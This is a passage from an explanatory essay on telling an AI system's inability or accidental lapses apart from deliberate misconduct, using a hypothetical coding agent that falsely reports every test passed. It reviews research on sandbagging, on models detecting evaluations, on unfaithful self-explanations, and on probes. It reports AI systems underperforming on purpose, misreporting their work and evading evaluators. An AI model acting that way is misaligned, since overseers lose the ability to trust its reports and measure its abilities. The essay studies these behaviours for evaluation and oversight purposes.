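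The agent's success rate alone could easily have misled an observer. In a later experiment on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with similar training did not seek out the coin but still collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels, which might suggest a partial grasp of the task. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent seems to have picked up most of its coins because they happened to be on the way.

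It is less clear that the original agent could have fetched the coin. Langosco and colleagues say that such an agent might not recognise the coin in a new position. When they trained agents with the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of levels, those agents were much better at going after it. This shows that slightly different training produces a coin-seeking agent, but not that the original agent was able to seek the coin. Its training never distinguished reaching the coin from running to the right, so it lacked information about what its designers wanted, much like the boat in CoastRunners.

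Shah, Varma and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the system was capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it received. When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent lost its skill, getting stuck and doing nothing coherent.

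They found a clearer case of ability in Gopher, a language model. They asked it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, and to ask the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied. It could add 6 and 2, but the examples had given it a tendency to ask at least one question first. The tendency is silly but harmless, and the model may not have understood the instruction to answer once it knew every value. But practice at arithmetic would not have stopped it from asking.

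### When apparent inability may be deliberate

A capable system might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Models also now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability.

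*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether testers could catch such models. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their ability. A second team tried to identify the underperformers, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and missed one of the underperformers, which it recommended as the only model fit to deploy. In a second round, when it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

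Training was much better at restoring hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the underperformers to full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. The contest involved only one team of testers, and people had deliberately trained some of the models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think that models that reason about their own strategy could be easier or harder to catch.

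It was still difficult in 2026 to show that a system could have done a task. A basic obstacle, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), is that testers have to measure underperformance against a model's true ability, which they may not know. Reading a model's internal activity with probes may not avoid this problem, because the results vary between models and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another, according to the overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

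Psychologists who assess people suspected of faking an impairment look for scores lower than guessing would produce. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing, and fewer than one guesser in a thousand will get 10 or fewer. A person who scores that badly has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, although a consistent misconception could have the same effect. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports a trial of this method on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) investigates that pattern as a warning sign, but concedes that a sophisticated model could imitate a weaker model's answer pattern as well as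 its score. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that an auditor could use its account of deliberate underperformance to bring out hidden abilities, but that a bad actor could use it to train systems that resist such attempts.

Success in testing is therefore better evidence of a system's ability than failure is. Once an investigator has ruled out coincidence, a long record of success shows the minimum a system can do, but a system with a long record of failure may still be capable of more. If a system hides its ability in tests, investigators will underestimate *a*, and its later failures will look more innocent than they are. But investigators who treat every poor score as a possible pretence will accuse systems that are incapable, and in the first round of Taylor and colleagues' contest the testers made that mistake three times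 as often as the opposite one.

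## Whether recognising the right answer shows the system knew better

To establish the knowledge step of the argument, an investigator has to show that the system had the right judgement available when it acted. The investigator can open a new session with the model behind the invoicing agent, describe the case, and ask whether an agent should report that every test passed when one failed. Any current model will answer no, but that answer alone does not show that the agent knew better when it filed the report.

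But models often judge an answer or action correctly when asked about it, yet fail to produce the right one unprompted. Similarly, people who can't recall a name can often pick it out of a list. A correct judgement afterwards shows what the model can recognise under the conditions of the question, which may be very different from the conditions in which it acted.

### What the later question adds

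Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, explain why this holds for different kinds of task. To check a fact, a model only has to choose between "true" and "false", but to state the fact it has to pick the right words from its whole vocabulary. Many computations are also harder to do than to check, and a model may prefer a better writer's prose to its own without being able to match it. A model that knows nothing can also get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

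The question may also supply information the system lacked. In the invoicing agent's session, the failed test was one line of output among perhaps thousands. Asking whether the agent was right to report success after a test had failed points the model to that line. The model's answer shows that it has learned the general rule that reports should be honest, but not that the agent had noticed the failure. It would be fairer to give the model the original output and ask for a summary.

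A model may also be able to state a rule but not apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but often made mistakes when classifying, writing or editing examples.

Finally, the later question usually comes in a fresh context. A language model's next word depends on all the text before it, including its own output, and models treat their own text differently from text that comes from elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how much worse models were at correcting an error in their own output than the identical error from outside. This "blind spot", which is zero if a model does equally well in both cases, was 41.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives the average for 14 open models as 64.5 per cent. Inserting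 a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made models more likely to correct it, so they had the ability and were not using it.

### Early measurements of the gap

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how common such contradictions were. On some tasks, they had the model write both correct and incorrect answers and later judge them. On others, they had it choose between two options in random order. If they had only asked each model whether its own answer was right, a model that always said yes would have looked perfectly consistent.

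GPT-4's answers and verdicts agreed 75.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement was 95.3 per cent on general-knowledge questions but only 62 per cent on puzzles that required changing one number in a sum to reach a new total. These figures don't show whether the answer or the verdict was wrong when they disagreed, though in the 7 + 8 example it was the verdict.

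*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports the opposite gap. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing the right answer from a set. On one summarising task, GPT-4 picked the correct summary every time when the alternatives were plainly wrong, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. Because the comparison is with people, it does not show that the models recognised good answers less often than they produced them. Still, the results suggest that failing a later check is poor evidence of ignorance, since a model may do a task well and still judge the result badly.

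### Stored, retrievable and active knowledge

These results are easier to interpret if we separate three senses of "know". Knowledge is stored if some context will bring it out of the model, retrievable if the model can produce it in response to the sort of task at hand, and active if it is present in the model's computation when the model acts. A later verdict mostly shows that the knowledge is stored, but the knowledge step requires it to have been active.

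Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the difference between the facts models store and the facts they can retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text of each article up to the point where the fact appeared. A fact counted as stored if a model given that text could usually supply it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed at the end. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the original text. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

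The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not reliably recall between a quarter and a third of them without time to reason. Reversed questions were harder for nearly all the models when they had to produce the answer, but no harder when the answer was one of several options. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models stored far more facts, and a larger share of their errors came from failing to recall facts they had stored. So as models grow, lack of information loses credibility as an excuse faster than failure to recall it does.

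*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes closer to measuring active knowledge. It studies retraction, in which a model gives a wrong answer and immediately takes it back. Models rarely did this, even when they could recognise the same mistakes in a separate session. The researchers trained a probe on unrelated questions to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, then used it to estimate whether a model "believed" its answer while writing it. Models retracted only when the probe indicated disbelief, and altering their internal activity to create disbelief made them retract more. This momentary belief often differed from the answer the models gave when asked the question directly. A model can therefore have stored the right fact and still, in this limited sense, believe a wrong answer as it writes it.

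### One wrong answer, step by step

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) recorded how this can happen in a single reply. GPT-4 was asked whether any US senator whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania had represented New Hampshire. The correct answer was no.

GPT-4 began with "Yes". It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it had already answered before it searched for a senator who fitted. In these experiments its first token was "Yes" or "No" about 96 per cent of the time.

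That "Yes" became part of the text GPT-4 was continuing, and a reply that starts this way normally names someone. GPT-4 named John P. Hale, who did represent New Hampshire, and correctly added that he had graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827. This didn't fit the answer it had already given, and it then said that Hale had later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School.

In a new session, the researchers asked whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 said no, it was Bowdoin.

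GPT-4 knew the fact about Bowdoin all along, because it wrote it in the original reply. But its later verdict doesn't prove that it knew the false claim was false. Someone who believed that Hale had gone from Bowdoin to law school in Pennsylvania might also name Bowdoin as his alma mater. A simpler example from the same experiments avoids that problem. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 745, then correctly said in a separate session that 13 does not divide it.

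Zhang and colleagues asked 1,500 questions of three kinds, about senators, prime numbers and connecting flights. GPT-4 got 83 per cent of them wrong, and on average it recognised 87 per cent of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers. ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent. These rates may overstate the models' ability to spot their false claims. For the number and flight questions, the right verdict on a false claim was always "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

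When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83 to about 4 per cent. GPT-4 could retrieve the knowledge and skill it needed, but not in time to use them when it began its answer with the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the false explanations came from a tendency, learned in training, to stay consistent with the text so far. That explanation involves a goal only in the thin sense that applied to Codex and its buggy examples.

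### Correct information inside a wrong answer

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal activity. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four small open models to predict from this activity whether an answer was correct. The probes worked best when they read the activity at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The researchers then had the models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. On some types of question, including those where a model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, this was 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the usual ways of selecting an answer.

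Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found more extreme cases. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models, and added the correct answer if it never came up. For 9 per cent of the questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Judged only by repeated attempts, the models could not answer these questions.

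These results are weak grounds for accusing a model of concealing such an answer. The probe shows that a trained classifier can pick out the right answer from the model's internal activity, but not that the model's own later steps use that information. In these studies the probe also had access to each candidate answer, so it measured recognition rather than recall. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) separates two signals that such probes pick up, one that depends on the flow of information from the question to the answer and one that comes from the generated answer alone. The second arises only as the model generates the answer, so it could not have guided the model's choice of that answer.

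Orgad and colleagues also found that probes trained on one kind of task mostly failed on others, except where the tasks needed similar skills. An investigator therefore can't use a probe that detects wrong trivia answers to find out whether a coding agent knew its report was false.

### How much the gap has narrowed

By 2026 the gap between checking an answer and stating it had closed for well-documented facts but not for obscure ones. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on events from 2002 to 2024. For the most obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, the models could neither state nor check the answer. With more coverage they could check it, and with more still they could also state it. For share prices, which many sources record, both kinds of model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy.

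Basketball scores from around 2013 were in between. GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted it 80 per cent of the time when someone proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. If two people disagree about a score and each asks the model to confirm their version, it will confirm only the correct one in about 70 per cent of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4 per cent, both in 10 per cent and neither in the rest.

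To see how training produces the gap, Davidson and colleagues also taught open models invented facts. The models became able to check a fact earlier in training than they could state it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to state it far more than their ability to check it. When a fact was replaced with a new version, the models stated the new version but accepted both as true. An investigator testing whether a model recognises the right answer should also ask about the wrong one, because the model may accept both.

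More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy much in these tests, which seems to conflict with the large gains that Calderon and colleagues found. The difference may be partly due to the kinds of facts tested. A model can reach a band's name by recalling related facts, but few related facts lead to a closing price or a lottery number.

Researchers are still studying the gap between what models judge to be right and what they do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures it by asking a model to judge a scenario as an observer, then placing it in a matching scenario as the agent and logging what it does. According to the paper, post-training, the later training that shapes a model's conduct, determines whether the model acts on its own moral judgement. That would make the gap partly a matter of disposition. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) aims to train the inconsistency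 away, and defines a consistent model as one that never generates a response it believes to be incorrect. The frontier models of early 2026 did not meet that definition on questions about old basketball scores.

### Asking a model to explain itself

Investigators often also ask a model why it did something. The answers tend to be fluent and contrite, but that doesn't make them accurate. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to tell which text a teenager had written, then learned the correct answer and explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but in its independent sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence.

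A model may also confess to things it did not do. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests whether models admit to traits that nobody trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to them on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5 per cent for two Qwen models. Some of the confessions about citations may have been true, since models invent citations without being trained to. But an investigator who expects Llama to confess has a fair chance of getting a confession whether or not it is true.

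Other questions lead models to deny harmful behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own conduct with what they did. When researchers asked directly, the correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. Predictions were also more accurate when models were asked about AI assistants in general rather than about themselves, which suggests that what little accuracy they had came from general knowledge of such systems.

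Asking a model about its internal state can change that state. In *Don't Ask* (2026), asking for a numerical self-rating moved the internal state that a probe was tracking by about three standard deviations, almost regardless of the question's subject. Asking how the model had felt while writing its previous response did little to recover the earlier state.

Models also leave real influences on their answers out of their explanations. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct option came first in every worked example. Models learned to choose the first option but generally gave other reasons for their choices. When researchers planted hints in the prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

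Some of a system's reports may still be useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who distinguished between people reporting information they attended to during a task and explaining why they reached a decision, which takes further inference. On that view, it is better to ask the invoicing agent what the test output contained than why it announced success. Even then, an agent that still has its transcript may just be rereading it, which the investigator could also do.

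### Whether models can observe their own states

A self-report would be stronger evidence if models could inspect their own internal activity, and some experiments suggest they can do this to a limited extent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed one and correctly named the concept, but according to the paper, further details in its descriptions may have been embellishment.

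Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection. A model might notice only that something is unusual, so they added a condition in which they left the internal activity alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a topic. Two open models that could detect real injections also reported injections in this condition. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell prompt manipulation from injection. The researchers could not test the Claude models from the original experiment, and they conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that models lack the ability.

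*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that prolonged training on a decision task could lead models to describe their learned preferences accurately, even without training to describe them. In the accurate models, the internal components that mattered for deciding overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting. If this extends beyond the paper's restricted setting, investigators could check whether a self-report draws on the same components as the decision. Nobody has yet shown that this works for an agent's account of a long coding session.

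### Judgements made before the act

Suppose a model whose correct judgement was active while it acted would give the right verdict afterwards 95 per cent of the time, and a model whose judgement was not active would do so 85 per cent of the time, because the question supplies what was missing. An investigator who starts with a 50 per cent belief that the judgement was active should move only to about 53 per cent on hearing the right verdict. This limits what we can infer from what OpenAI's o3 later said about its own cheating, or from the separate answers of the model that attacked a real software project in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

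The evidence is much stronger if the right judgement appears before the act, in the same context, and without anyone asking for it. If the invoicing agent writes "the rounding test still fails" in its working notes and then tells the developer that every test passed, the investigator no longer has to wonder whether the agent had found the failing line or only recognised it when questioned. The closer the note is to the report, the less likely it is that the agent lost track of the failure in between. The evidence is stronger still if the agent also writes that the developer would want to know about the failure, because this shows that it recognised the rule as well as the fact.

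Asking the agent for such a judgement just before it reports would not be equivalent, because the question would remind it to check, and it might then report honestly when it otherwise would not have. Asking could be a good safeguard, but it would reveal little about what was active in the sessions where nobody asked.

The absence of a note is weak evidence that the model didn't know. The unacknowledged hints showed that a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons before answering or acting, may not reflect everything that drives its behaviour. A probe could help if researchers had validated it on similar sessions and read it at the moment of the report.

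Even an active judgement may not control what the model does. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes cases, across three model architectures, in which a model judged that a rule should block an action and still preferred that action. The researchers could still read information about safety in the model's internal activity when it chose. Yet when they altered that activity in ways that strongly changed the stated judgement, the preferred action changed much less. The claim that such a model knew better holds, but we still need to explain why its judgement had so little effect on its choice.

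## How a system that knows the right action can still fail by accident

A fluent English speaker may say "the box of apples are on the table" and notice the error a moment later. The speaker knows how verbs agree with their subjects and didn't mean to get it wrong. Before blaming an AI system's dispositions for a failure, an investigator has to rule out similar accidents, in which the system had the relevant knowledge but something went wrong in using it.

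In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, their use of it in real situations. Speech would reflect competence directly only in an ideal speaker who never ran short of memory, lost attention or made a slip. Real speakers abandon sentences and change their plans halfway through, so linguists have to infer what speakers know from imperfect evidence. Asking speakers doesn't settle it, because they can be wrong about their own competence.

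### Fair tests for machines

Psychologists use the same distinction to study babies, who cannot say what they know. Babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know that things fall. They still drop their toys, apparently because they lack the motor control to act on that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should make similar allowances for machines. For example, some image-recognition programs give patterns of visual noise odd labels such as "crossword puzzle" because they can only choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose labels from the same list, they matched the programs' choices more often than chance would predict.

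Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no guidance about the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A few examples could hardly teach a model English grammar, so they probably showed it what the test required.

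Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways a model's competence can stay hidden. A test may require an extra skill. For example, models often do better at identifying which of two sentences is better English when researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to each sentence than when they ask it for an explicit judgement. A model may also have too little computation. One experimental model, which refines its internal state in repeated rounds before answering, filled a gap in a sentence wrongly after a few rounds and correctly after more. Finally, one internal process can interfere with another. A small network learning clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results until further training removed the memorised answers.

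### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) drew on about 1,000 recorded errors and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one of his examples, a driver plans to stop at a fish shop on the way home from work. The route is almost the same as usual, so the driver has to remember to turn off at one particular point. If the plan is not active enough in the driver's mind at that moment, habit takes over and the driver gets home without fish. Norman calls this a capture error.

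James Reason, another psychologist, classifies errors by intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. In a slip or a lapse, the plan was adequate, but a fault in execution or memory kept the person from carrying it out. In a mistake, the person did what they planned, but the plan was wrong. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes these errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. The first three hospital examples below are Reason's.

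| Type | In a hospital | In the invoicing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A doctor writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 | The agent has the failed test in view but writes its usual closing line |
| Lapse | A nurse gives a dose late | The agent read the failure early on and has lost track of it |
| Mistake | A junior doctor doesn't know that kidney patients need a different dose | The agent wrongly concludes that the failed test doesn't count |
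| Violation | A nurse skips a required check to save time | The agent knows that it should report the failure and reports success |

Mistakes are evidence of inability and violations are evidence of the agent's goals, but slips and lapses are evidence of neither, and skill does not eliminate them. According to Reason, they happen mostly to people who know what they are doing, during routine tasks in familiar circumstances. He says the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they often do several things at once. He also warns against inferring an error's cause from the damage it does, since an ordinary absent-minded slip can contribute to a disaster in a nuclear power plant.

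In *The Argument from Slips*, the philosopher Santiago Amaya (2021) describes cases in which competent and willing agents fail to act as they intend. He rejects the explanations that the person was not acting with an intention or simply had a false belief. Someone acting out of habit can act against what they believe at that moment. A driver who goes home out of habit, without the fish he meant to get, need not have come to believe that the fish was at home, and he certainly did not stop wanting it. People may still deserve blame for a slip, but it is poor evidence of what they wanted.

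This is harder to apply to AI systems, because a learned habit is also a disposition, so we again have to ask whether it tends towards a result. The driver's habit is only a tendency to follow a route, and it would operate in the same way on a day when going straight home was a bad idea.

An investigator can look for the same indifference in the agent. Some developers write a test before the code it checks and run it once to make sure it fails, so a failure at that point is the result they want. An agent that is merely in the habit of writing "all tests passed" might write it anyway, whereas an agent that tends to make itself look successful would report the failure.

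### How agents lose track

A language model's record of a session is its context, the text it can read at once. As a session grows, an instruction near the beginning competes with more later material. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) measured how this kind of clutter affects decisions. Most of the systems they tested were "System One" models, which choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out their reasoning.

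In one experiment, each system received the record of a session and an ordered list of four rules, and had to apply the first rule whose condition held. The record contained all the facts the rules depended on, as well as irrelevant ones. A model called JEV answered separate questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given only a list of those facts, but 79 per cent of the time when given the full record.

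Moving the relevant evidence to the end of the record raised JEV's accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. Adding a list of the relevant facts after the record raised it to 97 per cent, while adding a list of irrelevant facts lowered it to 75 per cent. Irrelevant facts were the main problem for another model, Clef, and removing them raised its accuracy by 33 points. JEV never applied a rule whose condition was false, but it often skipped a rule and applied a later one that also fitted, or acted on a true fact unrelated to the rules.

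Agents can also lose information when their context fills up and the software replaces earlier text with a summary. If the summary omits the failed test, the agent no longer has a record of it when it writes its report, so the knowledge step of the argument fails even though it held an hour earlier. Summaries can preserve errors too. When Li and colleagues gave the reasoning model GPT-6.1 its own answers about the facts as a summary, its accuracy hardly changed, because the answers repeated its misreadings.

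However, facts are not always lost by accident. The model often writes the summary itself, and a tendency to leave out bad news could affect the summary as easily as the final report. An investigator who finds that the failed test was left out of a summary still has to find out why.

Models may also read a new rule but keep following the old one. When Li and colleagues edited the policies in the agents' instructions, the models read the changes correctly but acted on them in only 22 to 72 per cent of cases. This resembles a capture error, though it could also reflect a stable preference for the familiar rule.

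A model can also fail by chance, because developers usually have it pick each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Suppose a session contains 1,000 points at which one wrong token could spoil the work, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.1 per cent each time. It will then write at least one wrong token in about 63 per cent of sessions. It may correct the error, but otherwise it will continue from it.

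### Reasoning correctly and acting otherwise

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which a model repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. A player has to balance pressing buttons that have given high rewards against trying others that might give higher ones. The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to use a standard method that scores each button by its past rewards plus a bonus for having been pressed only a few times.

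Gemma's calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When they did, Gemma pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases, and in 58 per cent it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Researchers call this the knowing–doing gap, but "accident" is a poor name for such a regular choice. Gemma seems to have tended to stick with buttons that had already rewarded it, which is a mild goal-based explanation. When the game made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. The smallest version of Gemma had a different problem. If one button appeared repeatedly in the history, it chose that button 96 per cent of the time, however small the reward, compared with 14 per cent for the largest version. The larger model mostly avoided this copying but still favoured buttons that had already rewarded it.

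Two studies from 2026 found similar gaps in other small models. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a version of the same game with three options. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had reasoned correctly, it acted on its reasoning 41.6 per cent of the time, not much more than the third expected from random choice. A model the researchers had trained to read scientific papers did so 50.3 per cent of the time.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which it walked into a wall even though it answered correctly, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They also interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In 161 instances its preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these it answered every question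 about its surroundings correctly both before and after the change.

The model always made the move it preferred at the end of its reasoning, so an unlucky last token doesn't explain these choices. But its earlier text strongly affected which move it chose. Adding one sentence asserting that its second choice was correct usually made it switch, so a stray remark might lead a model to the wrong move even when it has understood the situation. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

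Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 19,663 situations that included simulated homes, text games and customer service. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. That share was generally larger for more accurate systems and largest for GPT-6.1.

Many of the errors were not accidents, so this does not show that capable systems fail mainly by accident. Some were not errors at all. In three simulators, between 34 and 96 per cent of the actions marked wrong after GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly were as good as the official answer. Other errors came from a lack of skill. In the simulated homes, giving JEV more facts raised its accuracy by about 5 points, but telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised it by 16. JEV could describe the room,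 but it could work out the next sub-goal for itself only two-thirds of the time.

### Whether the distinction can excuse anything

Almost any failure goes away with enough help, so a system's defenders can always say it would have succeeded under better conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute of this kind. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting, which models do badly without tools. If defenders can blame every failed test on some extra skill it required, no result can count as evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

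Refusing all such excuses would also be unfair. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against a double standard in which researchers dismiss people's errors as failures of performance but treat a machine's errors as proof that it lacks competence. If a memory lapse excuses a person who stumbles over a long sentence, a comparable limit should excuse a model.

Firestone answers that allowances sometimes make no difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, called Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and none of the allowances Firestone considered seemed to explain the failure.

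Anyone who attributes a failure to performance therefore has to identify the limit responsible and predict what the system would do without it. The system should recover when the investigator removes the load, and irrelevant help of the same length should not have the same effect. JEV passed both tests. In the puzzle dispute, the investigator can let the model count with a programming tool. If the model still fails on the shuffled alphabet, difficulty with counting does not explain the failure.

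For the invoicing agent, the investigator could rerun the end of the session with the failed test result moved to just above the point where the agent writes its report. In the earlier calculation that allowed for lapses, the probabilities after a single failure were 31 per cent for a contrary disposition, 62 per cent for a lapse and a small remainder for inability. Suppose that moving the test result prevents all lapses, that a contrary disposition still produces a false report half the time, and that an agent without the ability always fails again. A second false report would then raise the probability of a contrary disposition to about 72 per cent, and an honest one would lower it to about 20 per cent.

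Recovery alone does not prove that the failure was a lapse, because an agent that favours looking successful might also report honestly when the failed test is too conspicuous to hide. The investigator should also keep the session long and cluttered, and vary whether an honest report would make the agent's work look bad. Forgetting should be about as common in both cases. An agent that has merely lost track should also sometimes report a passing test as failed, although less often if its sessions usually end in success and it assumes the usual outcome when it can't remember.

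### Whether a model has a competence apart from its behaviour

Chomsky could treat a speaker's grammar as one cause of speech among several, alongside memory and attention. A language model has no obvious division like this, because the same weights produce its good and bad answers. Someone might reasonably object that "competence" is just a name for how the model behaves under conditions its supporters prefer.

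Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which does not assume humanlike knowledge. Whether something counts as an outside limit on that capacity then depends on how the system works. A failure caused by parts that play no role when the system succeeds does not show that the capacity is missing. In the clock-arithmetic network, for example, researchers could find the general method while memorised answers were still spoiling the network's results.

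Nobody has traced a coding agent's reporting in this way. Finding information inside a model is not enough to show that it drives the model's behaviour. Okcu and colleagues could tell from gpt-oss-20b's internal activity how settled its choice of move was. But altering that activity to steer the model towards a particular move worked only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random alteration of the same size.

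Sometimes a model can solve a problem reliably only as part of a larger system. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that write a correct procedure and then fail to follow it, although an ordinary program interpreter can run the same procedure without error. Such a model knows how to solve the problem in the sense that it can write the instructions, but it cannot reliably carry them out by itself.

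A model can be competent at a task and still fail it on one occasion, but for most purposes, a model that fails under every condition an investigator could arrange is not competent at it. An agent that loses track in every long session cannot do long sessions, and its users may not care whether this is a lack of competence or a performance failure. Either explanation would count against blaming the agent's false reports on its goals.

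## Random and systematic errors as a sign of the cause

Suppose a developer reruns the end of the invoicing agent's session many times. If the failure was a lapse, the agent should lose track of the failed test on only some runs, and its mistakes may differ from run to run. If a goal caused the failure, that goal should be present on every run and push them all towards the same result. The spread of errors might therefore help to separate accidents from contrary dispositions, and an investigator can measure it without looking inside the model.

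Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, drew this contrast in an essay in March 2023. Fears about superintelligent AI often assume that it would single-mindedly pursue a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that intelligence brings such consistency, since intelligent people keep changing their goals and undermining their own plans. According to his "hot mess theory", the more intelligent an entity is, the less it seems to pursue any single goal. If that holds for AI, its failures should look more like industrial accidents than like the results of a plan.

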